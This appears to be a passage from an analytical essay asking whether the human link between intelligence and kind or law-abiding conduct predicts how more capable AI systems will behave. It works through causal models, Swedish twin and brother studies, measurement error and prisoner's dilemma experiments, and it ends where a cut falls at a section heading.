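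A shared trait can affect a correlation by changing the effect of another cause. *Interactive causes and causal selection* defines a causal interaction as a case in which the effect of one factor on another depends on a third. For example, turning up the gas on a grill makes a bigger flame only if there is oxygen. *Causal Models* leaves oxygen out of its equations for the grill because it assumes there is enough. Someone who had only ever cooked on Earth might conclude that more gas always makes a bigger flame, which is false where there is no oxygen, such as on the Moon.

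Shared motives could be a background condition that determines whether intelligence makes people behave better or worse. Intelligence generally makes people better at getting what they want, so more of it will tend to produce more help if nearly everyone wants the people around them to do well, and more cruelty if they enjoy other people's suffering. Intelligence could therefore have a direct effect on human behavior that still depends on shared motives. Anyone who expects smarter machines to behave better too needs either an effect that holds whatever a mind wants or some reason to think that machines will want the right things.

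### Joint evolution and the human range

Even if intelligence and empathy evolved together in the human species, that wouldn't automatically explain differences between people alive today.

*Decomposing functional trait associations in a Chinese subtropical forest* found that pairs of tree traits, such as leaf nitrogen and leaf mass per unit of area, varied together between species but showed no significant pattern among individuals of the same species. Human ancestors could likewise have gained both intelligence and empathy over millions of years without the cleverer people of any generation being more empathetic than their neighbours.

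Joint evolution could still have left a common cause behind. If some genes affect both intelligence and empathy, and people still differ in those genes, the two traits will be correlated today. Joint evolution alone doesn't establish that such genetic differences exist, but family studies can test for them. For machines, what matters is whether the process that makes them intelligent also puts them under the pressures that made humans empathetic. A machine wouldn't need human genes to face those pressures, and even a very human-like intelligence could develop without them.

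The narrow range of human ability limits how far anyone can safely extend the pattern. It doesn't cause the pattern, though people sometimes list it among the explanations. Growing older makes children taller, by about six centimetres a year between the ages of two and twelve, but extending that rate to age forty would predict a height of more than three metres. Extending the link between intelligence and kindness beyond the human range could produce a similar error, even if the effect within that range is entirely direct.

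### Two invented populations with the same correlation

An example with made-up numbers shows why we can't determine what would happen in a machine from the human correlation alone. We can measure intelligence in standard deviations from the average, so that one unit is about 15 IQ points, and helping on a similar scale.

In Model A, intelligence affects helping directly:

helping = 0.4 × intelligence + noise

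The noise stands for everything else that affects helping, such as mood and opportunity, and has a standard deviation of 0.9. The 0.4 is a *care weight*, which is the same for everyone and stands for the shared motives that turn intelligence into help. The variance of helping is 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97, so its standard deviation is about 0.98. The correlation between intelligence and helping is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41.

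In Model B, intelligence has no effect on helping. A hidden factor, perhaps a healthy childhood, affects both:

intelligence = 0.64 × hidden factor + noise

helping = 0.64 × hidden factor + separate noise

The noise in each equation is just large enough to give each trait a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the traits is 0.64 × 0.64, which is again about 0.41.

A researcher who has only the test scores and the helping scores cannot tell which model produced them, even with data on a million people. Under both models, someone who scores two units above average on the test helps about 0.8 units more than the average person. The models make different predictions only about what happens when somebody raises an agent's intelligence and changes nothing else.

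| Comparison or change | Helping in Model A | Helping in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a person who already scores 2 units higher | about 0.8 higher | about 0.8 higher |
| Raise a person's intelligence by 2 units | rises by 0.8 | no change |
| Raise by 2 units the intelligence of an agent with a care weight of 0 | no change | no change |
| Raise by 2 units the intelligence of an agent with a care weight of −0.4 | falls by 0.8 | no change |

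*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. The table shows why this needs its own science. The first row is a prediction about people as they are, and both models get it right. The other rows are about interventions, and no amount of the same data would help predict their results.

In Model A, the correlation depends on the average care weight in the population. If half the people had a weight of 0.4 and the other half −0.4, intelligence would strongly affect everyone's behaviour but the correlation would be zero. So if Model A is right, a positive correlation in humans is evidence that human motives are fairly kind on balance. We can't use it to infer the care weight of an agent that got its motives in some other way.

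In Model B, the way to increase helping is to raise the hidden factor, and each extra unit of it adds 0.64 to both traits. Machines might also have a hidden factor, such as how careful their developer is. A careful developer might produce systems that are both more capable and better behaved than a careless developer would. More capable machines would then tend to behave better, but a developer who made them more capable without that care would not make them behave better.

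Both models are much simpler than real people. In Model A, for instance, caring affects helping only through intelligence, so an agent of exactly average intelligence helps just as much whether its care weight is positive or negative. Real people who care about others presumably help them more at any level of intelligence. Real effects are also unlikely to be linear.

### Carrying the human finding over to machines

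Even if Model A were known to be right for humans, applying it to machines would take a further step. The standard treatment of this problem comes from Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*. They imagine that researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect of the treatment at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can take the effects they found in Los Angeles and average them according to the ages of New Yorkers:

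P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *y* is the outcome, *x* is the treatment and *z* is age. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means that someone assigns the treatment instead of observing who takes it. Suppose the treatment cures 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. If half the people in Los Angeles and three-quarters of those in New York are older, the treatment will cure 20% of people in Los Angeles and 25% in New York.

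This works only if the researchers understand why the cities differ. Suppose they had recorded language skills instead of ages and found a difference between the cities. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If they are older, the difference may matter a great deal. The figures for language skills could look the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a finding carries over is "a causal, not statistical notion". They draw one causal diagram for both populations and mark every place where the mechanisms might differ. If every mechanism might differ, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

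The same formula applies to machines if *x* is intelligence, *y* is helping and *z* is an agent's motives. The effect of making machines more intelligent is then the average of its effects on agents with different motives, weighted by how common those motives are among machines. We can estimate some of these effects from human studies, because humans have a range of motives, but we can't estimate the effect on an agent that wants only to make paperclips, because no such humans exist. Similarly, reweighting the Los Angeles results can correct for New York's different mix of ages, but it can't supply the effect on people over sixty if the trial included none.

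The calculation also assumes that intelligence and motives combine to produce behaviour in the same way in machines as in people. That seems a reasonable guess for simple cases, since a cleverer agent of any kind should be better at getting what it wants. But psychologists have trouble deciding which findings carry over even between groups of humans, who have far more in common with each other than with a language model. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* proposes similar diagrams for working out which findings from one culture hold in another.

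### Why knowing an agent's motives matters more

If someone already knows what an agent wants, the human correlation adds very little. In Model A, the agent's care weight and intelligence are all anyone needs to make the best possible prediction of how much it will help. The figure of 0.41 was useful only as evidence about the care weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Reichenbach gives an example that works in much the same way. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. But once you know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer doesn't help you predict the storm. If it is broken and doesn't fall, a storm is just as likely. Reichenbach's term for this is *screening off*, which means that the barometer and the storm are no longer correlated once the pressure is known.

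Someone who knew that a machine's only final goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to expect more kindness from it after learning that clever people commit fewer crimes. Nor would they need crime statistics to expect help from a machine they knew cared deeply about people.

Even then, the human data might still help us estimate how much better people get at acting on good motives as their intelligence rises, which could be a rough guide for a machine with similar motives. If a superintelligence could reconsider its goals, as Müller and Cannon think, knowing its goals today would not be enough to predict how it will behave later.

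Nobody knows what motives a future machine will have, and even the motives of existing systems are hard to establish. The correlation between intelligence and good behavior in humans is therefore still some indirect evidence about how a machine would behave. How much weight to give it depends on how likely the machine's motives are to develop the way human motives do.

### Averaging over the explanations

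Nobody is certain which explanation is right, so it makes sense to give each one a probability and average their predictions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that each unit of intelligence increases helping by 0.4 units in every possible mind, and an 80% chance that raising a machine's intelligence has no effect on how much it helps. The expected effect is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.08, a fifth of what we would expect from the human pattern alone.

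The 20% could come from reasoning like this. Before looking at any human data, the person gives a 10% chance to a universal law that intelligence makes minds kinder, and another 10% to a universal law that it makes them crueller. The remaining 80% goes to explanations specific to humans, which are equally likely to produce a positive or a negative correlation in people. The human correlation turns out to be positive. That rules out the law of cruelty and half of the human-specific explanations, leaving 10% for the law of kindness and 40% for the remaining human-specific explanations. The law of kindness now has a probability of 10 out of the remaining 50, or 20%.

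So the human evidence doubled the probability of a universal law and raised the expected effect from zero to 0.08. The human pattern is therefore some evidence about machines. But these numbers are invented, and someone who started with a 1% chance for each law would end up at only 2%.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, so it does not require the starting probability to be zero. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* allows that the motives of superintelligent machines might still be strongly correlated, as human motives are.

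The result also depends on what the other explanations predict. Assuming they all predict no effect favors the optimist if some machines might have goals that conflict with human welfare, because greater intelligence would make those machines more harmful. If 10 of the 80 percentage points of probability assigned to these explanations shift to an effect of −0.4, the expected effect falls from 0.08 to 0.04. If 20 points shift, it falls to zero.

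An average can also mislead when the stakes are high. In the original example, the average effect is 0.08, but each explanation predicts either 0.4 or zero. There is a four-in-five chance that making the machine more intelligent won't make it more helpful. Someone deciding whether to build a very powerful machine should probably pay more attention to that chance than to the average.

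## Comparing twins and brothers to look for shared causes

Comparing pairs of brothers can separate Model A, where intelligence itself increases helping, from Model B, where a hidden factor such as a healthy childhood raises both, which even data on a million strangers cannot do. Suppose two brothers had equally healthy childhoods. Under Model B, one may still score higher because of the noise in the equation for intelligence. That noise is unrelated to helping, so on average the more intelligent brother will help no more than the other. Under Model A, he will help 0.4 units more for each unit of difference in their intelligence.

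A *within-pair estimate* is the link between intelligence and behaviour that researchers find by comparing siblings or twins with each other. Its main advantage is that it controls for factors the pair shares, even those researchers haven't measured or thought of. According to *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies*, these factors include upbringing and stable characteristics of the parents, such as their education. Comparing identical twins also controls for inherited genes, because both twins have the same ones.

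Most possible common causes are things that brothers have only partly in common, and then the result can be surprising. Let *h* be the correlation between brothers on the hidden factor in Model B, and *s* the correlation between their intelligence. The within-pair estimate is then

0.41 × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − s)

Among Swedish brothers, *s* is about 0.49. Intelligence has no effect in this example, so the correct estimate is zero, which is what a researcher would get if brothers shared the hidden factor completely (*h* = 1). If *h* is also 0.49, the estimate is 0.41, the same as among strangers. If brothers are no more alike in the hidden factor than strangers are, the estimate is about 0.80, nearly twice as large. This happens because most brothers are fairly alike in intelligence, so when two brothers do differ, a difference in the hidden factor is a likely cause.

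Full brothers share about half of the genetic differences between people, so *h* is about 0.5 for a purely genetic common cause. Comparing full brothers would remove almost none of that cause's influence.

### Giving and voting among Swedish twins

Elinder and Erixson, economists at Uppsala University, published their comparison of twins in *The Economic Journal* in 2025. The study covers 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979 whom the army tested at 18 or 19. The economists tracked behaviour decades later through government registers of charitable gifts from 2012 to 2015, voting in the 2009 European Parliament election, and cars that run on electricity, ethanol, natural gas or biodiesel.

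In Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), Erixson gives the final figures, in which an intelligence score one standard deviation higher went with a 40% higher chance of giving, a 31% higher chance of voting and a 14% higher chance of owning an eco-friendly car. In the 2023 draft of the paper, where these percentages differ by at most one, Elinder and Erixson also report the increases as 7.1 percentage points for giving, 12.8 for voting and 1.7 for cars. Giving has the largest relative increase, but voting has the largest increase in percentage points, because only about 17% of the men had made a gift that counted, while about 43% had voted.

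The draft uses 5,890 pairs of male twins, and the published version uses 5,786. In 70% of the pairs in the draft, the brothers' scores differed by at least one of the test's nine bands. When Elinder and Erixson ignored which twins were brothers, the slopes were similar to those for other men, at 7.6 points for giving and 12.9 for voting. When they compared each twin with his brother, the slopes fell to 4.7 and 4.8, both still clearly above zero.

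Elinder and Erixson conclude that shared background accounts for almost half of the original link. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, puts the share at about half in the published version. But this average combines a 38% fall in the slope for giving with a 63% fall in the slope for voting. Voting may be more of a family habit than giving. Brothers who grew up hearing the same political arguments might both vote, or both stay at home, whatever their test scores.

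The results for cars add little. In the draft, the slope hardly changed among twins but was only just statistically significant, and Petrova reports that it was not significant in the published version. A car also counted if anyone in the household owned it, so the results may reflect a man's wife rather than the man himself.

The draft identifies twins as men with the same parents and the same quarter of birth, which mixes identical and fraternal twins. Fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than ordinary brothers, so the comparison controls for home, school and neighbourhood much more thoroughly than for genes.

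Elinder and Erixson also tried to account for personality, another possible common cause. Army psychologists had rated each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings correlated at 0.38 with the test scores, so personality could have produced some of the link. But among twins with equal test scores, the man with the better rating was no more likely to give or vote. This is some evidence against the idea that clever men give and vote more because they tend to be steadier people. It's weaker evidence about kindness, because the psychologists were judging who would make a good soldier.

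Elinder and Erixson also tested whether intelligence worked through education, income, marriage or children. In the draft, adjusting for all of these barely changed the twin estimates. In the university's account of the published paper, Erixson says education plays an important role and income does not explain the link. They call the link "direct" because so much of it remained after these adjustments. This report uses "direct" more broadly, to include an effect that works through schooling, though a machine that never went to school would miss that effect.

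In their draft, Elinder and Erixson write that, as far as they know, nobody has found a feasible way to estimate an unbiased causal effect of intelligence on anything. Uppsala University describes the findings more strongly, saying they suggest a "direct and profound impact" of intelligence on behaviour.

The link that remains when twins are compared is also with conduct, not motives. Elinder and Erixson's evidence on motives comes from a survey in which 581 of the men rated their own altruism. Men whose intelligence scores were one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic on average, but this came from an ordinary comparison between men, not between twins. Elinder and Erixson's agreement with the respondents also prevented them from checking whether the men who rated themselves as more altruistic gave more.

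### Violent convictions among Swedish brothers

Thomas Frisell, Yudi Pawitan and Niklas Långström did a similar study of violent crime, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012). They followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 and counted convictions up to 2009 for offences such as assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual offences. They knew of only two earlier studies that had compared siblings, one with 105 delinquents in 1936 and one with 411 London twins in the 1990s. Neither found a significant link within families, but both were far too small to rule one out.

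They used a *probit* model, in which each man has an underlying tendency towards violence and is convicted if it passes a threshold. When they compared full brothers with men in general, the coefficient was −0.19, meaning that each step up the nine-band scale lowered the tendency by 0.19 units. If a man with a 5% chance of a conviction had scored two bands lower, which is about 15 IQ points, his chance would be about 10%.

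Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for social background using family income, whether the boy lived with a single mother, and how urban the area was. The coefficient moved only from −0.19 to −0.18. On its own, this small change would suggest that childhood circumstances hardly matter.

Comparing brothers changed it much more. Within pairs of full brothers, the coefficient was −0.10. With this figure, the man who scored two bands lower would have a little over a 7% chance instead of 10%. The coefficient was −0.13 within pairs of half-brothers who grew up together, and −0.16 within pairs of half-brothers who grew up apart. So the more of their background two brothers shared, the less their difference in intelligence predicted which of them would be convicted.

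### How errors in the test can look like a shared cause

Some of this fall would have happened even without a common cause. A man who sleeps badly before the test scores below his real ability, and errors like this weaken the measured association more when researchers compare brothers than when they compare unrelated men.

The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that is not measurement error. If the reliability is 0.9 and men's scores have 100 units of variation, 90 units are real and 10 are error. Full brothers' scores have a correlation of 0.49, so brothers share 49 of the 100 units. All 49 are real, because the error in one brother's score is unrelated to the error in the other's. That leaves 51 units of variation within pairs, including all 10 units of error. Error therefore makes up about 20% of the differences between brothers, compared with 10% of the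 differences between strangers, so it hides more of the true link when brothers are compared.

With *r* for reliability and *s* for the correlation between brothers' scores, the coefficient to expect within pairs if there is no common cause is

(ordinary coefficient ÷ r) × (r − s) ÷ (1 − s)

For full brothers and a reliability of 0.9, dividing −0.19 by 0.9 gives −0.21, the coefficient a perfect test would show. Multiplying that by 0.41 ÷ 0.51 gives −0.17. With a reliability of 0.8, the result is −0.14.

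| Brothers compared | Correlation between their scores | Expected with reliability 0.9 | Expected with reliability 0.8 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brothers | 0.49 | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Frisell and colleagues could not find a published reliability for this test. When the army retested some men on its predecessor one to four years later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89. The newer test was supposed to be better, so they think its reliability is about 0.8 to 0.9. Measurement error could explain the whole fall to −0.10 only if the reliability were between 0.6 and 0.7.

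Measurement error thus accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall among full brothers, and some common cause accounts for the rest. Measurement error also makes the within-pair figure of −0.10 too small. If the test's reliability is 0.9, a perfect test would have given about −0.12 within pairs, against −0.21 between men in general. If it is 0.8, the figures are −0.16 and −0.24. So roughly 60 to 70% of the link between intelligence and violent crime remains when full brothers are compared, rather than the half or so that the raw coefficients suggest.

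Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error*, show that researchers can easily mistake measurement error for a shared cause. They simulated pairs of siblings in a world where one trait caused another and no shared cause existed. With a reliability of 0.7, a sibling correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, about 90% of the simulated studies found significant evidence of a shared cause. Larger samples make this mistake more likely, because they make it easier to detect a drop in the association within sibling pairs, even when that drop comes entirely from measurement error.

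Comparing identical twins also removes genetic causes, but the twins are so similar that little real difference is left to study. If their scores correlate at 0.8 and have a reliability of 0.9, half of the variation within pairs is error. Under those conditions, Gustavson and colleagues found a false sign of a shared cause in about 80% of their simulated studies. If an analysis of identical twins found no link between intelligence and conduct, it would therefore be weaker evidence against a causal effect than it seems.

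The results for giving and voting need a similar correction. Suppose the twins' test scores had a correlation of 0.7, a plausible guess for a mixture of identical and fraternal pairs, and a reliability of 0.9. Even without a common cause, measurement error should then reduce the slope for giving from 7.6 to about 5.6 points and the slope for voting from 12.9 to about 9.6. Elinder and Erixson observed slopes of 4.7 for giving and 4.8 for voting. On these assumptions, measurement error explains most of the fall for giving, while the family has a large influence on voting.

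Elinder and Erixson report in the draft that correcting for reliability barely changed their results. That is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic unless the test was almost perfectly reliable or the twins were much less alike than twins usually are. If their correction was too small, they have underestimated how much of the link with giving remains.

### Homes or genes

The pattern among the brothers looks genetic at first. Half-brothers share about a quarter of the genes that vary between people and full brothers share about half, and the coefficient shrinks as the relationship gets closer. Extending the trend to identical twins would bring it close to zero, which would mean genes explain almost all of the link.

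Frisell and colleagues warn against this reading, and the formula with *h* and *s* shows why. Full brothers are about as alike in intelligence as they are in genes, so comparing them hardly weakens a genetic common cause. The same is true of half-brothers. The coefficient must have fallen because of something that brothers share more than they share intelligence, which suggests the home they grew up in. The half-brothers who grew up apart fit this idea, because their coefficient is what measurement error alone would produce. Frisell and colleagues also found a coefficient of −0.14 for 930 pairs of full brothers who had grown up apart. This is closer to zero than the ordinary coefficient but further from zero than the coefficient for full brothers who grew up together. With so few pairs, the true value could be anywhere from −0.21 to −0.07.

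They suggest that parenting may be a shared cause, including how much parents stimulate their children's minds and whether they abuse or neglect them. This would help explain why adjusting for income and single mothers made so little difference, since two families with the same income can treat their children very differently.

A genetic common cause could still explain some of the link that remained among full brothers. Frisell and colleagues mention impulsivity, which is about as heritable as intelligence. If the same genes made some men both less intelligent and more impulsive, full brothers who differed in those genes would show a link between intelligence and violence even if intelligence had no effect on it.

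In *Paternal antisocial behavior and sons' cognitive ability*, Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2016) studied 1,177,173 Swedish sons. They found that sons whose fathers had a criminal conviction of any kind scored 0.28 standard deviations, or about four IQ points, lower than other sons. If the father's conviction was for violence, the gap was 0.49 standard deviations, or about seven points.

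A violent father might harm his son's development, or the two might simply share some genes. PsyPost's *Sons' intelligence linked to fathers' criminal history* describes how researchers tested these explanations by comparing cousins whose fathers were half-siblings, full siblings, fraternal twins or identical twins. The sons of identical twins were the most informative. Suppose only one twin has a conviction. Because the twins have the same genes, their sons inherit the same genetic risk from them on average. If living with a criminal father lowers a boy's ability, the convicted twin's son should still score worse than his cousin.

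The gap was smaller the more closely related the fathers were, and it disappeared when they were identical twins. Latvala and colleagues conclude that genes explain most of the link between fathers' crimes and sons' ability, that the immediate family's environment explains none of it, and that the crimes themselves do not lower the sons' ability. Identical twin fathers of whom only one has a conviction must be rare, so that comparison is less precise than one would expect from a sample of more than a million.

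This seems to conflict with the finding that brothers who grow up together share something important besides genes, but one study compares a man's ability with his own criminal convictions and the other compares it with his father's. Brothers also share a school, a neighbourhood and friends, any of which could affect both of them without having much to do with their father's record.

The genetic result is also less of a problem for a direct effect of intelligence on conduct than it may appear. Genes could affect intelligence and conduct separately, which would make them a common cause, but they could also affect intelligence, which then affects conduct. In that case, a father whose genes gave him lower ability would be more likely to commit crimes because of it, and a son who inherited those genes would score lower too. Latvala and colleagues would have seen the same pattern either way. We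 can tell from their study that criminal homes are probably not the explanation, but not which of the two routes the genes take.

### Self-control, school and social class

Studies that measure genes directly can look for the path from genes to behaviour. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a trait or outcome, in this case staying in education. In *Genetics and Crime*, Wertz, Caspi and colleagues (2018) calculated these scores for two groups of people followed since early childhood, one in Britain and one in Dunedin, New Zealand. People whose score was one standard deviation lower were 33% more likely to have a criminal record in the British group and 21% more likely in Dunedin. Even among people with low scores, most had no record.

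The British group consisted of twins, so Wertz and colleagues could roughly estimate how much genes matter for crime overall. The correlation for having a criminal record was 0.81 between identical twins and 0.61 between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the difference gives an estimate of the genetic share, about 40%. Another 40% or so comes from what twins share for other reasons, such as their home. The genetic share could be anything from 5% to 81%, but on these estimates both shares are large enough that they could include causes that also affect intelligence.

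Their most useful result for explaining the link concerns self-control. They had tested the children's intelligence at age five in Britain and between seven and eleven in Dunedin, and had rated their self-control using reports from parents, teachers and others. When they looked at intelligence alone, children who scored one standard deviation lower had a 58% higher risk of a criminal record in Britain and a 27% higher risk in Dunedin. After they adjusted for self-control, trouble with schoolwork, truancy and the polygenic score, the British figure dropped to 11% and the Dunedin figure to almost exactly zero, and neither was statistically significant. The link between self-control and criminal records weakened much less. Children whose self-control was one standard deviation lower were still 80% more likely to get a record in Britain and 48% more likely in Dunedin.

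One interpretation is that intelligence has little effect on crime, and seemed to have one because intelligent children tend to have more self-control. If so, self-control, or whatever produces it, is the common cause. But the adjustment also included schoolwork and truancy, which could be steps by which intelligence affects crime. A less able child may fall behind, come to hate school, start skipping it and get into trouble. Comparing children with the same school problems would then hide a real effect. Adjusting for self-control alone would have been more informative, though even that would hide part of the effect if intelligence helps children learn self-control.

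The Swedish results for giving and voting look different, because personality ratings that included persistence explained none of the link there. Self-control might well matter more for staying out of fights than for giving to charity, in which case the same common cause would not explain both patterns.

Schooling itself is unlikely to start people on crime. In both groups, people who left school with bad qualifications were much more likely to have a criminal record, and in Britain their risk was more than four times as high. But most of the British offenders had received their first caution or conviction before they were old enough to leave school. Bad qualifications at leaving cannot explain those early offences, although trouble in earlier years of school might.

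The timing also counts against the idea that bad behaviour lowers intelligence. The British children took their test at five, long before they were old enough to face criminal charges. An unruly five-year-old could still do badly on the test because he will not sit still.

Social class is hard to separate from genes because parents pass on both. In the groups that Wertz and colleagues studied, children with lower polygenic scores tended to come from poorer families. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that a polygenic score for education explained 3.0% of the variation in children's cognitive ability and the same share of the variation in one measure of their families' social position. A child's genes cannot have determined what job his father had before the child was born. So a link between such scores and crime may reflect class as well as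 biology.

Wertz and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for family circumstances and the parents' antisocial behaviour. The extra risk associated with a lower score then fell from 34% to 20% in Britain and from 23% to 17% in Dunedin. Measures of family background are always incomplete, so the true figures could be lower still.

A better method uses the fact that each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If researchers know both parents' genes, they can compare children who could have inherited the same genes and see how those who happened to get more favourable ones turned out. This is a natural experiment, because social class doesn't affect which of the parents' genes a child gets. Alajääskö, Aguiar-Palma and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Genetics of educational attainment and social problem behaviors*, with between 3,090 and 4,510 young people aged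 6 to 18, depending on the analysis. They split the polygenic score for education into a part that reflects cognitive ability and a part that reflects other qualities that help people at school. Higher scores were associated with fewer problem behaviours, and the association was strongest for the cognitive part.

This is better evidence for a direct effect than any comparison of ordinary brothers, since neither class nor parenting can easily explain it. It is still not conclusive, because conception randomly assigns genes rather than intelligence itself, and genes that improve cognitive ability may also calm children down by some other route. The evidence also concerns problem behaviour in children, which is very different from generosity in adults.

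### What twins do not share and what everyone does

Twins grow up in the same house, so comparing them should remove most of the influence of lead in the paint or the air. Elinder and Erixson name lead, air pollution and alcohol during pregnancy as possible common causes for this reason, but they don't estimate their effects. Twins don't share everything, however, even before birth.

One twin often gets more nourishment in the womb. *Neonatal health and long term outcomes* (2026), which uses Swedish and Norwegian registers and includes about 17,000 twins, reports that birth weight is more strongly associated with school grades and years of education than other measurements at birth are. *Differences in birthweight between twins predict later intelligence test scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the heavier twin tended to do better on cognitive tests as a child and young adult.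 If better nourishment also makes a child less impulsive, it is a common cause that comparing twins does not remove. It could explain a larger share of the differences between twins than between strangers, because twins have fewer other reasons to differ.

Twins also influence each other. If the cleverer one votes and takes his brother along, the register will show no difference between them, and the within-pair estimate will miss a real effect of intelligence. A clever twin who leaves all the charity work to a willing brother would produce the opposite error.

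Smarter offenders are probably better at avoiding conviction, and comparing brothers doesn't correct for this either. The smarter of two brothers would have the same advantage as the smarter of two strangers, so some of the link between intelligence and violent crime that remains when brothers are compared probably reflects differences in conviction rather than in violence.

All these problems concern differences between people, and better data could reduce them. But even perfect data on twins could not show whether the effect of intelligence depends on a background condition that both twins share, such as sympathy. In Model A, the within-pair estimate is 0.4 because the care weight is 0.4, and comparing more twins would not show what happens when that weight is zero.

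### Raising intelligence without the common cause

Neither of the invented models fits the human evidence on its own. Shared causes seem to account for perhaps a third of the link between intelligence and violent convictions, a larger part of the link with voting, and an uncertain part of the link with giving. Genes that affect both traits could account for more, since comparing full brothers or fraternal twins is a poor way to detect them.

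Suppose that each extra unit of intelligence among people goes with 0.4 units more helping, half from a direct effect and half from a common cause. Someone who picks a person two units more intelligent can then expect 0.8 units more helping, but making an artificial agent two units more intelligent would add at most 0.4, because the agent gains nothing from the half due to the common cause. Even that gain requires the agent's motives to be like those of people.

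Designers could try to replace the missing cause, but this is harder than copying a list of human advantages. Self-control, for example, mostly does good in people because the impulses it restrains are often violent and the plans it protects are usually harmless. The same self-control would make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous.

A comparison like the one between brothers could show whether developers' care is a common cause of ability and good conduct in AI models. Models from the same developer, trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power, are somewhat like siblings. If developers' care explains the link between ability and good conduct, the link should be strong across the industry but weak or absent within each family of models.

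## Testing whether intelligence itself makes people cooperate

Much of the link between intelligence and good conduct remains when researchers compare brothers, so differences between family homes cannot explain all of it. The main alternative to a common-cause explanation is that intelligence improves conduct directly, by helping people see that cheating now will leave them worse off later. Hall makes this argument about honesty, and economists have tested a similar idea in the laboratory. It should appeal to optimists about machines, because a clever agent wouldn't need to be kind to behave well.

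### When continued cooperation pays

The economists' usual test is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. In the experiments that matter most here, a player earned the following points, which the experimenters later exchanged for money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
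| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 50 points instead of 48 if the partner cooperates and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 25 each when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

In the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, the same two people play for many rounds, so each can punish the other for defecting. Experimenters usually let chance decide when the game ends, because players who knew which round was the last would have no reason to cooperate in it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning could extend back to the first round.

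Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn

48 + 48δ + 48δ² + … = 48 ÷ (1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets 50 points in the first round and 25 in each later one, or

50 + 25δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 48 ≥ 50(1 − δ) + 25δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 2 ÷ 25, or 0.08. The general condition is

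δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect.

With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Steady cooperation then earns 4 × 48 = 192 points, and immediate defection earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With only a 5% chance, immediate defection earns slightly more, 51.3 points compared with 50.5.

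This condition shows when cooperation can be worthwhile, but a player doesn't know in advance what the partner will do. A player who cooperates in the first round with someone who always defects loses 13 points. At a 75% chance of another round, cooperating with a partner who reciprocates earns 67 more points than defecting, so it is worth trying if at least 16% of partners reciprocate. At a 50% chance, the gain is only 21 points, so at least 38% of partners must reciprocate.

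### Cooperation in groups of similar ability

The economist Garett Jones (2008) combined 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities since 1959. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam that correlates strongly with IQ. But universities with high scores differ from others in many ways. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a LessWrong post about the result, suggests that learning cooperatively at school might raise both pupils' test scores and their willingness to cooperate, which would make it a common cause.

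The same person thought the result had no implications for AI because everyone in the sample had human motivations. That conclusion is hasty. If students cooperate because it earns them more points, any agent that wants points has the same reason to cooperate.

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports a more informative experiment. Students took a test of completing visual patterns, and two days later the experimenters put them in separate sessions with people who had scored similarly. The students did not know how they had been sorted, and of about 100 who were asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence. The students played for 45 minutes. After each round, their game had a 75% chance of continuing, and whenever it ended they got a new partner.

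In the first five games, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% among the higher scorers but stayed at about 40% among the lower scorers. The higher scorers decided faster and so got more practice, but they cooperated more even when Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds.

The groups' similar levels of cooperation at the start count against the idea that the cleverer students were simply nicer. A nicer person should be more willing to cooperate with a stranger in the first round, before there is anything to learn from. When asked afterwards, the groups also didn't differ in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

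Proto and colleagues sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap had mostly closed by the end. Agreeableness seems to have helped people start cooperating, whereas intelligence helped them continue.

### Small lapses in games with a temptation

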